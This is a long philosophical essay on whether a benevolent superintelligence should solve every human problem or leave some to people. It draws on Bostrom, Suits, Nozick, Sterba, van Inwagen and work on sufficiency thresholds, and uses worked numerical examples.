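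A commenter doubts that the comparison holds, because the rules people want are about things like threats and cruelty, and applying them may take intelligence. People might then still end up living under an alien mind, though a fairly friendly one. A reply under the post points out that judges also reason in complicated ways, yet people can often predict their rulings because they can reason the same way. That is a fair answer for an obvious threat, but it is less convincing when a husband has frightened his wife for years without ever saying anything that sounds like a threat.

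Control by the people has its own weakness, because a majority that can shut the machine down or rewrite its list can also remove the protection of a minority. In 2004 Yudkowsky took seriously the possibility that 80 per cent of humanity would vote to disenfranchise the other 20 per cent. Requiring the minority's consent to such changes would protect it, but would also let a small group block a change that almost everybody needed.

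The reply therefore weakens the charge of domination but does not defeat it. A superintelligence with a short public list and a working off switch would dominate people much less than one that simply meant well. It might even dominate them less than employers, police forces and violent husbands do now. But its power would be non-arbitrary only if people could use the switch, and a machine able to stop all human coercion could presumably stop them from reaching it.

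### Topping up or giving the same to everyone

How a superintelligence delivers a minimum determines how much people's own efforts still matter. Popper wanted everyone to have a minimum income, and the million-dollar example in *Free to Optimize* shows the difference between two simple ways to provide one.

In the first method, the AI tops people up to $1,000,000. Someone who would earn E dollars on their own receives 1,000,000 − E, or nothing if E is above a million. A person who would earn $999,750 gets $250. In the second method, everyone receives $1,000,000 whatever they earn, so their total is 1,000,000 + E.

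| Own earnings | Total with a top-up | Total with a flat gift |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| $500,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,500,000 |
| $999,750 | $1,000,000 | $1,999,750 |
| $1,200,000 | $1,200,000 | $2,200,000 |

With the top-up, the first three people end up with the same amount, although one did nothing and another earned almost a million. Below the line, each extra dollar people earn reduces the AI's gift by a dollar, which amounts to a 100 per cent tax. With the flat gift, people keep every extra dollar they earn.

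One of the two voices in Yudkowsky's post objects that the AI hands over $250 and leaves, so anyone who then stopped working would have only $250. The other replies that the AI would have foreseen this and paid the whole million. A commenter puts it more simply by asking what the AI would have done if the person had worked harder or less hard. If the AI gave everybody the same $250, it would not undermine their efforts.

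A flat gift costs far more. A superintelligence short of resources could compromise by reducing the gift by 50 cents for each dollar earned. Someone who earned $999,750 would then receive $500,125 and finish with $1,499,875, and each dollar they earned would still add 50 cents to their total.

A flat gift preserves the link between effort and outcome, but people might still make less effort. Yudkowsky mentions parents who put a hundred million dollars in a trust fund and raise children with little reason to do anything. Those children, too, keep every dollar they earn on top of the trust. A flat gift would have to be modest to preserve people's motive to make an effort.

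A flat gift also can't guarantee a minimum when people can lose what they have. If someone gambles away the whole million, the AI would have to pay again to keep them above the minimum, which is a top-up. Similarly, a superintelligence could give everyone a body that doesn't age and bones that seldom break, but a careless climber could still fall to her death.

So a superintelligence would need both methods. It could give everyone the same sturdy body, safe water and protection from violence, and rescue individuals only when those failed. The rescues would make some effort pointless, since a climber who will always be saved from death no longer needs skill to stay alive. Few climbers would miss that, because a fall could still break a leg, end the season and let somebody else reach the summit first.

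## Solving everything, preventing only extinction, or letting each person choose

The urgency test, sorting by kind and the guaranteed minimum all divide problems into those a superintelligence should solve and those it should leave to people. It could also avoid this division by solving everything, doing only enough to keep humanity alive, or asking each person what they want solved.

### Leaving nothing unsolved

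The argument for solving everything starts with the people restraint would harm. The Bayesian Investor blog's *Book review* (2024) quotes a footnote in which Bostrom imagines an advanced civilisation arriving on Earth and resolving to "preserve the ecosystem in its natural splendor", especially the predators, among whom the visitors count psychopaths. Their restraint would harm the people living near those psychopaths.

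Milder problems, such as the town's quarrel or an open conjecture, have victims too. A defender of this view can say that if people would miss having problems, they should set themselves new ones that harm nobody.

The philosopher David Pearce would remove more problems than almost anyone else. In *The Hedonistic Imperative* (1995), he proposes using genetic engineering and other biotechnology to end suffering in people and wild animals. Happiness would still vary, but at a higher level. If moods now run from −10 to 10, they might then run from 20 to 40. A novelist whose chapter failed would drop from 35 to 25, and she would know from the drop to try again. Pearce also expects people to become more active, because misery often makes them give up.

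His proposal leaves people more to do than it first seems. It changes how a failed chapter feels, but the novelist still has to write the next one. A superintelligence could carry it out in full and still leave every conjecture, novel and town charter to people. The proposal would conflict with restraint mainly over painful feelings that people want to keep, such as grief for a parent.

Bostrom (2024), in *Deep Utopia*, considers a world where machines have solved much more than that. He calls this world "post-instrumental" because no practical purpose requires human effort. He asks what people would live for if a superintelligence solved everything, without arguing that it should. According to Hammerton's (2024) review of the book, Bostrom worries less about the loss of jobs than about "deep redundancy", in which machines can improve people better than people can improve themselves. Tiny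 robots could keep a person fit while she slept, so she wouldn't need to exercise, and an AI could edit her brain, so she wouldn't need to study.

Part of Bostrom's answer is artificial purpose, which means pursuing goals even though nobody needs the result. The Independent reports his example of climbing Everest. If artificial purpose is good enough, a superintelligence has no reason to leave real problems for people to solve.

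### Can chosen obstacles replace real ones?

Bernard Suits, a philosopher of sport, tested this idea in *The Grasshopper* (1978), whose hero is the insect in Aesop's fable that plays all summer and dies in winter. Research Outreach (2020) describes the book's underlying conflict as between the ant's ideology of work and the Grasshopper's ideology of play. The Grasshopper defines playing a game as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". Golfers, for instance, could drop the ball into the hole by hand, but they choose to hit it with a club from far away.

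The Grasshopper then describes a utopia in which people can have a beautiful house or a complete understanding of the universe by snapping their fingers. In the New Statesman's (2019) summary, they eventually go back to carpentry and bricklaying because these take skill, and their lives come to consist mainly of games. *Utopia and the meaning of life* (2019) concludes that people should look for challenges to overcome for their own sake.

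Suits's own ending is less cheerful. In a passage Mitchell quotes in *Reconsidering The Grasshopper*, the utopians decide that if their lives are merely games, those lives are "scarcely worth living". They start to believe that houses built by people are better than houses built by computers, persuade their neighbours, outlaw the machines and finally forget that carpentry was ever a game. They end up with problems reserved for people, but only by deceiving themselves about why those problems exist.

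Suits also tells the story of Ivan and Abdul, two generals who have retired to a town called Rien-à-faire, French for "nothing to do". They take up games but find the rules arbitrary and cheat, until a game of chess turns into a brawl. They conclude that a fight to the death is the only game without artificial rules, and agree to start the next morning. The Grasshopper points out that waiting until morning is itself a rule. Most people can enjoy golf even though the rules forbid them to carry the ball to the hole. But people like the generals, who can't care about a goal unless they're allowed to use any means to reach it, would find little to do in a world of chosen obstacles.

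Whether a chosen obstacle can replace a real one therefore depends on what someone wanted from the real one. A carpenter who loves working with wood can carry on, but one who loves knowing that a family would be cold without her can't, because the family could have a house instantly without her help. Her loss illustrates the objection from stakes. According to the blog Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*, Bostrom has an ingenious reply: one person could pledge to be sad unless another climbs Everest, so that the climber would have somebody to save.

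The reviewer reasonably finds this gimmicky, because the need is created only so that someone else can meet it. The reviewer gives a football World Cup as a more natural example. Supporters are really disappointed when their team loses, and they didn't start following football to give the players a purpose. The carpenter could likewise make a chair for a friend who wants one made by her and not by a machine. She would then have someone to work for, although her friend wouldn't go cold without her work.

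Bostrom also questions whether people need to be useful at all. The philosopher Thaddeus Metz argues that a meaningful life must produce value in the world. According to Hammerton, Bostrom replies by asking why it wouldn't be enough to be a virtuous person who loves the good things that already exist. Perhaps it would be, and such a life might also contain far more pleasure and beauty than any life today. But Hammerton notes that Bostrom doesn't explain how to weigh these goods against a loss of meaning. Without that explanation, Bostrom's argument shows that life in a solved world could be good, but not that it would be better than life in a world with a few problems left.

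Some chosen obstacles also depend on things that nobody knows. The Astral Codex Ten review imagines that scientists understand genes and training so fully that a computer can tell every weightlifter exactly how much they will lift next year. The few people with the best genes would compete to follow the perfect training plan, and one would lose because he missed a session for his mother's funeral. A superintelligence could keep the sport interesting by not publishing its forecasts, but that would leave a question unanswered.

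Bostrom sees a reason to leave some mysteries unsolved for a time. In *Transcript for Interview with Nick Bostrom* (Bi, 2025), he says that people with extremely long lives might not want the answers to all the great mysteries at once. He suggests that "ignorance might become a scarce commodity", and that people might save some of it for a special occasion, like champagne from a rare year.

The reviewer wonders about letting people erase what they know and start again. A mathematician could forget a proof and enjoy finding it again, which would satisfy anyone who cares about discovery but not about being first. However, she would have to live apart from everyone who remembered the proof, and she would have nothing to teach them when she found it. Solving everything and letting people choose their obstacles would work well for climbers and carpenters, but much less well for mathematicians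 like her.

### Preventing extinction and then waiting

In *Would we even want AI to solve all our problems?*, Soares says people should use the first powerful AI for the smallest act that would end the period of acute danger and give them time to work out how to build superintelligent friends. He hopes those friends will eventually help make a wonderful future, but he thinks nobody should attempt that on the first try, under time pressure and without knowing what they are doing.

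Soares argues for restraint because people could easily make a mistake when they build the AI. His argument doesn't concern the value of human effort, and it would no longer hold once people had good grounds to trust a superintelligence. A restrained superintelligence is benevolent by definition, so the argument applies to it only while people can't tell whether it is benevolent.

Even a trustworthy superintelligence might have to wait for people to decide what they want from it. In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord proposes that humanity first reach existential security, a state in which the risk of existential catastrophe is low and stays low. People would then hold a "long reflection" on what kind of future would be best, and only afterwards try to achieve it. William MacAskill also discusses a long reflection in *What We Owe the Future* (2022).

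They both fear that people will make a mistake permanent. Yudkowsky imagines Americans of 1800 seeing the America of 2000. Many would have been horrified that federal law had ended slavery in every state, and even most abolitionists would have recoiled from marriages between black and white people. A superintelligence that made the values of 1800 permanent would have prevented some of the best changes of the next two centuries, and people today presumably have blind spots too.

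If the superintelligence only prevented extinction while people reflected, about 620 million people would die in ten years at Bostrom's rate of about 62 million deaths a year. More than six billion would die in a century, even if the yearly number stopped growing.

We can roughly estimate how much reflection would have to reduce the risk of a permanent mistake to justify the deaths that occur during the delay. Suppose such a mistake would be as bad for everyone alive as dying. Each year, 62 million of the world's 8.2 billion people die, or about 0.76 per cent. For people alive today, another year of reflection is then worthwhile only if it cuts the risk by more than 0.76 percentage points. If the risk began at 10 per cent, removing it completely would justify at most about 13 years of waiting.

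Bostrom's more detailed models of the risk that a newly launched superintelligence kills everyone also tend to favour short delays. The best wait is usually less than ten years, unless the initial risk is very high and safety work progresses slowly. He recommends developing the technology quickly and then pausing briefly before fully deploying it, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He also warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good.

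These results count only living people, but Yudkowsky writes of trillions of future lives or more. If a permanent mistake would harm 8.2 trillion people, waiting a year would be worthwhile even if it cut the risk by only one in 130,000. Someone who gives those future people full weight could therefore accept a very long reflection, rather than the few years that someone counting only the living could accept.

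But neither of them has to accept the deaths. A superintelligence could cure disease and ageing immediately and still give people as long as they want to decide what to do with the future. A cure for malaria doesn't commit humanity to any view of the best kind of life, and the people it saved could take part in the reflection. Death is permanent for the person who dies, so the fear of irreversible mistakes is a reason to save people first.

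One drawback of ending death is that it could make old values harder to change. If slavery's defenders had all lived on and kept voting, America might have changed more slowly. But a government that let pensioners die of curable diseases to speed up moral progress would appal almost everyone, and it could try education first.

Preventing only extinction might not protect the reflection either. In *Beyond existential risk*, MacAskill and Assadi (2026) criticise Maxipok, Bostrom's principle that reducing existential risk should be the overwhelming priority. They say it assumes that most possible futures are either almost worthless or almost as good as possible. They think people can also change the long-term future by affecting which values, institutions and distributions of power become locked in.

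Suppose a small group takes over the world during the reflection, kills nobody and bans all debate about the future. An AI that prevented only extinction would let it happen. To keep the reflection going, a superintelligence would have to stop anyone from seizing that much power and protect people's freedom to argue. It would also have to keep watching for dangers for as long as the reflection lasted, because small risks add up. A danger with a one in 1,000 chance of destroying humanity each year has a 63 per cent chance of doing so within 1,000 years.

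The smallest safe act could therefore be large. A commenter on Soares's post doubts that people could rule out extinction or a permanent dystopia without quickly building superintelligence. If the commenter is right, the first powerful AI would already be able to cure everyone, and people would have to decide whether to let it.

### Letting each person decide

The philosopher Robert Nozick doubted that any one society could suit everybody. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), he asks readers to imagine a single way of life that would be best for Wittgenstein, Elizabeth Taylor, Picasso, Moses and a long list of other people. He proposes a "framework for utopia" in which people may found, join and leave communities, and no community may impose its ideals on the others. A community may set strict rules for its members as long as they are free to leave.

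One town could ask a superintelligence to solve everything, a second could accept only medicine, and a third could refuse all help. The Astral Codex Ten review describes a similar "archipelago" of places with different levels of utopia, including one where people farm as the Amish do and go hungry if the corn fails. The urgency test requires putting a value on human effort, which is difficult. Letting people choose where to live would avoid this problem, because those who thought it worthwhile to settle quarrels unaided could live where that was possible.

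Some choices could be fatal. *Deep Utopia* briefly mentions zones without any utopian technology, where a climber on Everest could really die. The reviewer asks what should happen if a climber there falls into a crevasse and shouts that they regret their choice. A password agreed in advance would let climbers call for rescue, but some might want a zone with no password. Individual choice can't settle that case by itself, because the climber has made two conflicting choices and someone has to decide which one counts.

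Other people, such as infants and those with severe brain damage or Alzheimer's disease, can't choose at all. Yudkowsky raised this in 2004 as an objection to giving every individual their own wish. He thought humanity might require every mind to reach a certain maturity before deciding where to go next, so a six-year-old would first have to grow into an 18-year-old. Nozick also saw a difficulty with children, who need to know what other communities offer, though their parents may have joined a community to keep them from finding out.

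A superintelligence would therefore need a separate rule for people who can't choose. It could treat sick babies even in the town that refuses all help, and make sure that older children there knew they could leave. The town's adults would then have less control over their way of life than they wanted, but the control they gave up would be over their children's lives.

Yudkowsky also objects that starting with separate individual wishes would make mistakes permanent. Nobody would have the authority to change the rules for how those wishes interact, so any error in the rules would last forever. If humanity instead began by deciding together, it could later agree to let each person decide alone. He compares this to a hatch that opens only one way. He says individual choice "would make sense" as a final arrangement. When a questioner protested that libertarians don't impose their will on others,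 he answered that choosing libertarianism for all of humanity would impose their will.

This is a good reason not to build Nozick's framework into the first superintelligence, but a weaker objection to a framework that people adopt later and can amend. People would still have to agree on who counts as a person, when children may leave and what one town may do to another.

### One person's help and another person's choice

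Even competent adults can't always choose freely, because accepting help can give one person an advantage over another. Suppose Mei and Tomas are historians competing for the only permanent job in their field. Each values the job at 10 points and doing research without a superintelligence at 3. If both work unaided or both accept help, each has an even chance of getting the job, and that chance is worth 5 points. If only one accepts help, that person will get the job.

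| Mei's choice | Mei's points if Tomas works unaided | Mei's points if Tomas accepts help |
|---|---|---|
| Work unaided | 8 | 3 |
| Accept help | 10 | 5 |

Mei gains 2 points by accepting help, whatever Tomas does, and the same is true for him. Both therefore accept it and get 5 points each, although both would have preferred to work unaided and get 8. The superintelligence only offered each of them a choice, but each now has to take the help or risk losing the job to the other.

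The result is different when more people compete. If ten historians want the job and all work unaided, each has a one in ten chance of getting it and receives 4 points. But any one of them could secure the job by accepting help. Once three have accepted, each of them gets about 3.3 points. A fourth would get only 2.5 by accepting help, and so prefers to work unaided for 3. The other seven can still do their research unaided, but they have no chance of a career, and all ten are worse off than if nobody had accepted help.

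Sport has long had this problem. The Astral Codex Ten review says a cyclist who rides the Tour de France without steroids is in a hopeless position, and predicts that unfair advantages will become harder to define as people learn to redesign their bodies. The historians would face a similar difficulty if they agreed to ban help with writing but disagreed about whether a superintelligence may translate a letter or find a lost archive.

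A superintelligence could enforce an agreement more easily than a sports authority can, because it supplies the help. It could refuse to assist either historian unless both asked. But that would give Tomas a veto over Mei's work, which is hard to defend if she has no interest in doing research the slow way. The veto would be even harder to defend if they were medical researchers, because their patients would also have to wait.

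The superintelligence could instead make losing matter less. In the two-person example, accepting help is the better choice only if half the job's value exceeds the value of working unaided. If the superintelligence gave both historians a good income and access to the archives, the job might be worth 4 points to them instead of 10. Half of that is 2, less than the 3 points from working unaided, so both would work unaided even without a rule against help. Individual choice therefore works better when people already have enough to live on.

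Income wouldn't help if they each wanted to be the leading historian of their age, since only one of them can be. They could join a community where nobody uses the superintelligence for research and compete for first place there. That would satisfy Mei if she cared about her neighbours' opinion, but not if she wanted the whole world to read her book, because readers elsewhere could choose a book written with the superintelligence's help.

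## Whether any boundary can be principled

Every plan for restraint needs a line somewhere. Even a world of separate communities needs one, because somebody has to decide when a superintelligence may treat a sick child whose parents refuse its help. People who call such a line unprincipled can mean four different things, since a line could be principled for any of these reasons:

- It marks a break in kind. Being alive differs from being dead in a way that driving at 31 miles an hour doesn't differ from driving at 30.
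- Its exact place has a justification. Engineers may be able to say why a bridge's weight limit is 40 tonnes and not 41.
- A fair procedure chose it. Nobody becomes fit to vote overnight, but a parliament can fairly settle on 18 as the voting age.
- It survives reflection. People would still accept it if they knew more and had thought about it for longer.

A line can pass one of these tests and fail another. In 1959, Swiss men voted by about two to one against letting women vote in national elections. The vote followed the constitution, but they reversed the decision 12 years later. A speed limit doesn't mark a difference in kind and could just as well be slightly higher, yet most drivers who think about it still want one.

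### What a good God would prevent

Philosophers have argued for centuries about what a powerful and good being should prevent, because many people believe such a being exists. The problem of evil is the difficulty of explaining why a perfectly good and all-powerful God would allow terrible suffering.

James Sterba spent 12 years in a religious order and later became an atheist. Sterba, in *Is a Good God Logically Possible?* (2019), sets out three requirements that he thinks bind God and people alike:

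- Prevent the significant, and especially the horrendous, consequences of immoral actions whenever you can do so easily and without violating anyone's rights.
- Don't allow such consequences just to give people goods that they would morally prefer not to have.
- Don't allow them in order to provide goods that nobody has a right to, when there are countless unobjectionable ways of providing those goods.

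The chance to comfort a rape victim illustrates the second requirement. Comforting her is good, but any decent person would rather God had prevented the rape. Sterba adds that even the rapist would prefer this if he repented. With this requirement, we can also answer the altruist who fears running out of people to rescue, without comparing the altruist's loss with the victim's.

Sterba's argument then has five steps:

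1. Suppose that an all-good, all-powerful God exists.
2. Such a God would necessarily keep the three requirements.
3. If God kept them, he would not permit any significant or horrendous consequences of immoral actions.
4. Such consequences occur all around us.
5. Therefore, no such God exists.

Sterba would still have God leave a great deal alone. A torturer could imagine the torture, intend it and take the first steps, and God would intervene only when the torturer was about to hurt someone. God would also leave lesser wrongs to people. *On James Sterba's Refutation of Theistic Arguments to Justify Suffering* (Reichenbach, 2021) quotes a passage in which Sterba compares God to a just state, which doesn't try to stop every wrong because the attempt would interfere with freedoms that matter more.

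Reichenbach doubts that God could stop there. Suppose God removes the worst evils, those at level 7 on some scale. Evils at level 6 are now the worst, and a good God who could easily remove them should do so, then move on to level 5, and so on until none are left. People would have no reason to act, because God would do everything better.

Sterba (2021) replies in *Sixteen Contributors* that if God ended every serious illness, people would not come to see the common cold as they now see horrors. Sterba adds that if brutal assaults stopped, people would not start imprisoning one another for forgetting a friend's birthday.

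The reply answers the claim that "horrendous" only means "worst remaining", but it doesn't explain why God should leave people with colds if he could cure them with no drawback. Sterba tolerates lesser evils because preventing them would restrict freedom. That is a good reason to tolerate unkind remarks, which only constant policing could prevent, but a cure for the cold restricts nobody. So his reasoning gives a superintelligence grounds to cure colds and leave rudeness alone, which draws the line by whether prevention restricts freedom rather than by the size of the evil.

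### The boy in the car

Sterba also has to explain how people could develop their characters if God always stopped the worst harms. He imagines a bystander who sees two men forcing a boy into a car. If the bystander tries to help and is about to fail, God makes the rescue succeed. If the bystander does nothing, God still saves the boy by having a patrol car stop the kidnappers over a broken tail light, but only after they have terrified him for some time. People would learn that their own help made a difference.

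The philosopher William Hasker objects that God would then be running "a sort of moral kindergarten". Sterba changes the example in his 2021 reply. The harm that remains when a bystander does nothing is now significant but not horrendous, whereas in the 2019 book it was not significant. Sterba adds that he would argue for preventing significant harm too.

Reichenbach argues that if the leftover harm is trivial, it does little for anyone's character, and if it isn't, God is letting the boy suffer so that someone else can improve. I think this argument defeats the policy and that a superintelligence shouldn't copy it. The boy gains nothing from the bystander's lesson, just as malaria patients would gain nothing if humans defeated the disease after they had died. A superintelligence could stop the car at once, and the bystander would still have to live with having done nothing.

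### Why any line might be arbitrary

Peter van Inwagen, a Christian philosopher, defends God in *The Problem of Evil* (2006) by attacking the assumption that a good being would prevent every pointless horror. Van Inwagen (2005) makes the same case in an imaginary debate between an atheist and a theist. The theist tells a story that van Inwagen claims only might be true. Early humans turned away from God, and God wants them to return to him freely. They will do so only if they understand that life apart from him is horrible. The argument can be set out in six steps:

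1. God's plan requires people to see that they live in a world of horrors, so he must leave many horrors in place.
2. Preventing any single horror would make no difference to whether people see this.
3. So there is no minimum number of horrors that the plan requires.
4. Wherever God draws the line, he could therefore have prevented one more horror at no cost to the plan.
5. A good being may draw an arbitrary line when it has to draw one and no better line exists.
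6. So God may be perfectly good even though he allows particular horrors for no reason.

Van Inwagen compares this to asking for the minimum number of raindrops that would have kept England fertile in the nineteenth century. England needed rain to stay fertile, but no single drop made the difference.

Van Inwagen defends the fifth step with a prisoner called Blodgett, who is serving ten years for assault and asks to be released a day early. If prison does good only by deterring crime, and one day less would deter criminals just as well, then an official who must prevent every pointless evil should let him go. But Blodgett could keep asking for another day off, and after more than 3,600 requests he would serve no time at all. Van Inwagen concludes that the official has to refuse at some point. A welfare state is in a similar position, because however much it spends, another $1,000 would always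 save some family from misery.

The same repetition causes trouble for van Inwagen's own story. If preventing one horror never affects God's plan, preventing them all one at a time shouldn't affect it either, so the plan would need no horrors. Jordan argues in *Is the no-minimum claim true?* (2011) that the third step is false, and defends this view against critics who say he has overlooked how vague the matter is.

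Oliveira (2021), in *Vagueness and the Problem of Evil*, accepts the vagueness but denies that it makes the line arbitrary. The official may be unable to decide from deterrence alone whether Blodgett should serve the last day, but fairness might settle it, because other prisoners have served their sentences in full. Deterrence also depends on criminals expecting that requests like Blodgett's will fail. One reason can leave a range of acceptable lines, and another can determine where in that range the line should fall.

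Van Inwagen's argument also justifies arbitrary choices only within that range. Nobody can name the raindrop that kept England fertile, but a tenth of the rain would clearly have been too little. Similarly, if people could learn God's lesson from half the horrors in history, God couldn't defend the other half by saying he had to stop somewhere.

### What carries over to a machine

Sterba's requirements carry over to a superintelligence almost unchanged, since he means them to apply to any agent able to prevent harm. He uses them to argue that a good God doesn't exist. Applied to a superintelligence, they imply instead that it wouldn't be benevolent if it let people suffer horrors that it could easily prevent without violating anyone's rights.

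Those two conditions are harder for a machine to meet. God would know what a torturer was planning without surveillance, whereas a superintelligence might have to watch everyone. Sterba also argues that God would never have to choose between saving five people from an assault and saving two others farther away. A superintelligence with limited equipment might face that choice, and it could misjudge which group was in danger.

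The first step of van Inwagen's argument doesn't apply to a restrained superintelligence, because it has no plan that requires people to live among horrors. It wants people to have problems of their own, and they would still have plenty if it removed the horrors. Sterba's third requirement therefore doesn't allow it to leave a horror in place for the sake of human effort.

A superintelligence also lacks the authority that van Inwagen gives God. He describes Dorothy, who has heart pain and needs to stop smoking and lose weight. A doctor might withhold a painkiller because the pain would motivate her, and van Inwagen grants that this could be insufferably paternalistic. He thinks God, unlike the doctor, has the right to do this. A machine that people built to help them is surely closer to the doctor.

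The second step does carry over, and it works against restraint. If a superintelligence solved one more open conjecture, people would still have enough problems to work on. The same would be true of the next conjecture, and of the next town's quarrel over land. A machine that considered each case separately could end up solving everything, even though no single solution would do noticeable harm. To avoid this, it would have to fix a line in advance and keep to it even when crossing it once would be harmless.

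That line could be arbitrary without seriously wronging anyone. No mathematician would be seriously harmed if the superintelligence reserved 500 conjectures for humans instead of 499. But the line's exact position can become justified after it is chosen, because people make plans around it. Once the list was published, a doctoral student might spend three years on the five-hundredth conjecture because the superintelligence had promised to leave it alone, and that would be a good reason to keep the number at 500.

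### Problems that destroy the power to solve others

A guaranteed minimum is more plausible than most boundaries as a difference in kind rather than degree. The reason for leaving problems to people is that they should work on those problems themselves. The dead can't do that, and neither can someone in too much pain to think about anything else. Leaving agony or involuntary death for people to solve therefore defeats the purpose of preserving human effort. The same applies to a catastrophe that kills everyone, and to coercion severe enough to stop people from acting on their own decisions.

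Alan Gewirth built a moral theory on the conditions of agency in *Reason and Morality* (1978). He argues that anyone who acts for a purpose must regard that purpose as good. Nobody can act successfully without freedom and some degree of well-being, so every agent must regard these as necessary goods and claim a right to them. But an agent who claims this right simply because she is an agent must grant it to every other agent to be consistent.

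Alasdair MacIntyre objects in *After Virtue* (1981) that needing something doesn't give a person a right to it. That is a serious problem for Gewirth, who hopes to convince people who start with no moral commitments. The argument for a minimum doesn't need the disputed step, because anyone who wants restraint for the sake of human effort already cares whether people can make one. The argument is weaker against someone who wants restraint for other reasons, such as fear that the machine will make mistakes.

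The boundary is also less clear than it looks. Death ends a person's abilities permanently, but a migraine may end them for only a few hours. Coercion often leaves people able to do a great deal. Frederick Douglass taught himself to read while enslaved in Baltimore, partly by giving bread to white boys in return for lessons. If coercion belonged on the list only when it destroyed people's ability to solve problems, slavery might not always qualify. Slavery belongs there because of what it does to people, including those who achieve something despite it.

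### Taking in too much and leaving out too much

Poverty, dementia and addiction test whether the agency argument applies too broadly. A father who works two jobs and skips meals has little energy left for anything else, but poor people still solve difficult problems every day. It helps to separate, as Gewirth does, the basic goods people need to act at all, such as life and health, from those that let them achieve more, such as education and higher income. A superintelligence could guarantee food, shelter and medicine as basic goods, and leave a town to decide how to divide the rest of its wealth.

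The usual list of evils doesn't fully cover dementia. A woman with advanced dementia may be free from pain and threats and have years to live, yet be unable to follow a conversation. If the superintelligence wants people to be able to run their own lives, it should cure her. That conclusion is acceptable, since hardly anyone would want to leave dementia uncured to leave room for human effort.

Addiction is a harder case because recovery can be an achievement. A man who has been sober for 20 years may be prouder of that than of anything else. Another man may never manage a week, and a smoker may hold down a demanding job while addicted. The superintelligence could offer a cure that removed the craving and let each of them decide whether to take it. If someone's craving left him unable to decide, it might first have to reduce the craving enough for him to choose.

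The argument would cover far too much if it applied to everything that uses people's abilities, such as a land dispute that fills a town's evenings or a novel that takes ten years to write. But using an ability differs from losing it. The novelist can usually write another book afterwards, and may write it better.

Animal suffering is a greater difficulty for the agency argument. William Rowe's best-known example in the debate about God is a fawn that is badly burned in a forest fire and lies in agony for days before it dies. Van Inwagen admits that his story about human free will can't account for animals that suffered before there were people. The agency argument can't account for the fawn's suffering either, because the fawn was never going to solve a problem.

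Gewirth would give animals rights in proportion to their ability to act for purposes, but a fawn feels pain however little it can plan. Similarly, relieving the agony of a man with an hour to live won't allow him to accomplish much, but it would be monstrous to withhold relief for that reason. Agony belongs on the list because it is terrible to undergo, whether or not it also prevents people from acting.

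Including animals raises another boundary problem. Sterba thinks God should protect the basic needs of animals as well as people, but he wouldn't have God save every zebra from every lion, because a lion that could never hunt would no longer be the same kind of creature. A superintelligence might instead be able to make the zebra's death painless while still letting the lion hunt and eat it.

The list of evils therefore rests on at least two reasons. Some evils destroy people's power to run their lives, and some are too terrible for anyone to have to endure. Many evils fit both descriptions, but painless dementia fits only the first, and the suffering of Rowe's fawn fits only the second.

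### How much is enough?

Philosophers who study fairness also disagree about thresholds. Harry Frankfurt argued in "Equality as a Moral Ideal" (1987) that what matters is that everyone has enough, not that everyone has the same. He imagined ten people who each need five units of some resource to live, when only 40 units exist. If each person got four units, all ten would die, but unequal shares could keep eight alive.

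Five units is a real threshold because five keep a person alive and four don't. Most goods have no such threshold. In "Equality, Priority, and Compassion" (2003), Roger Crisp looked for one in the reactions of an impartial and compassionate observer. This observer would put the badly off first, but wouldn't feel the same concern for the rich when comparing them with the super-rich. Crisp suggested that 80 years of high-quality life might be enough for anyone.

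Few supporters of a guarantee against involuntary death would accept a threshold of 80 years. By that standard, a healthy woman of 81 who wanted to keep living would already have had enough life, so the superintelligence would have no special reason to save her. If one compassionate observer would stop at 80 years and another at 1,400, compassion alone isn't enough to set the threshold.

Paula Casal, in "Why Sufficiency Is Not Enough" (2007), separates two claims that defenders of thresholds often make together. The positive claim is that it is especially important for people to have enough, and the negative claim is that fairness requires nothing further once they do. She objects mainly to the negative claim. It is hard to believe that inequalities above a low threshold don't matter, or that people just below a high threshold should take priority over everyone above it.

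A guaranteed minimum requires only the positive claim. A man with a stiff knee may be well above any reasonable minimum, but a superintelligence that can fix his knee still has a reason to do so, and it needs a competing reason to hold back. Above the minimum, it therefore still has to weigh the benefit of a solution against what people lose by not finding it themselves. The minimum only ensures that this weighing never leaves someone to die or remain in agony.

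Much of the dispute about thresholds also concerns scarcity. A hospital with one bed may have to choose between a patient whose pain is at 8 on a ten-point scale and one whose pain is at 7. A superintelligence could probably treat both, so for it the threshold mostly determines when to stop helping. If people disagree about whether agony starts at 7 or at 8, it should offer relief at 7. At worst, some people would get more relief than they needed, whereas a threshold set too high would leave others in agony. The exact threshold is still hard to justify, but there is a good reason to err on the low side.

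### Four crimes and a cyclone

Governments have already drawn a line of this kind for one another. In 2001, an international commission set up by Canada proposed that every state has a responsibility to protect its people, and that other countries may step in when it fails. The commission would have allowed military action, as a last resort, to prevent large-scale killing or ethnic cleansing. The proposal also covered natural disasters in which a government couldn't or wouldn't help.

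When UN members adopted the responsibility to protect in 2005, they limited it to genocide, war crimes, ethnic cleansing and crimes against humanity. Three years later, Cyclone Nargis killed more than 100,000 people in Myanmar, and the military government obstructed foreign aid. The French foreign minister, Bernard Kouchner, argued that the principle should apply. Other governments disagreed because a cyclone wasn't one of the four crimes. In 2009 the UN secretary-general, Ban Ki-moon, warned that extending the principle to natural disasters, HIV/AIDS or climate change would undermine the agreement.

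A cyclone can kill more people than a massacre, so the list of crimes doesn't mark a difference in kind between what is terrible and what is tolerable. Its authority comes from the procedure used to adopt it, which was only partly fair. Nearly every government took part, but some were dictatorships that represented hardly anyone. The Security Council also decides case by case whether to use force, and any of its five permanent members can veto action.

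Whether the line is justified depends on why the governments drew it so narrowly. Many feared that powerful countries would use humanitarian language as an excuse for invasion. That fear is reasonable when the help comes from armies, and people might feel it about a superintelligence whose motives they couldn't check. They might then agree to a short list of cases where it could intervene, and add to the list later. But the fear gives much less reason to refuse help that involves no army. If a machine could have delivered food and clean water to the cyclone's survivors without taking control of Myanmar, it would be hard to explain to them why only victims of crimes were entitled to that help.

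### Who may draw the line?

At the end of the 2004 essay on extrapolated volition, Christian Rovner tells Yudkowsky that he is uncomfortable with a design that would let a majority of extrapolated humanity override a minority's rights. Yudkowsky shares the worry but refuses to write a bill of rights into the machine. He argues that the machine could learn which rights are inalienable only by asking people, and that programmers who answered for everybody would be taking over the world.

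He tests this by imagining that al-Qaeda's programmers were about to build a superintelligence and sincerely wanted advice. He would want them to consult all of humanity and allow for the possibility that they were badly wrong, rather than write in their own moral principles, so he follows the same advice himself.

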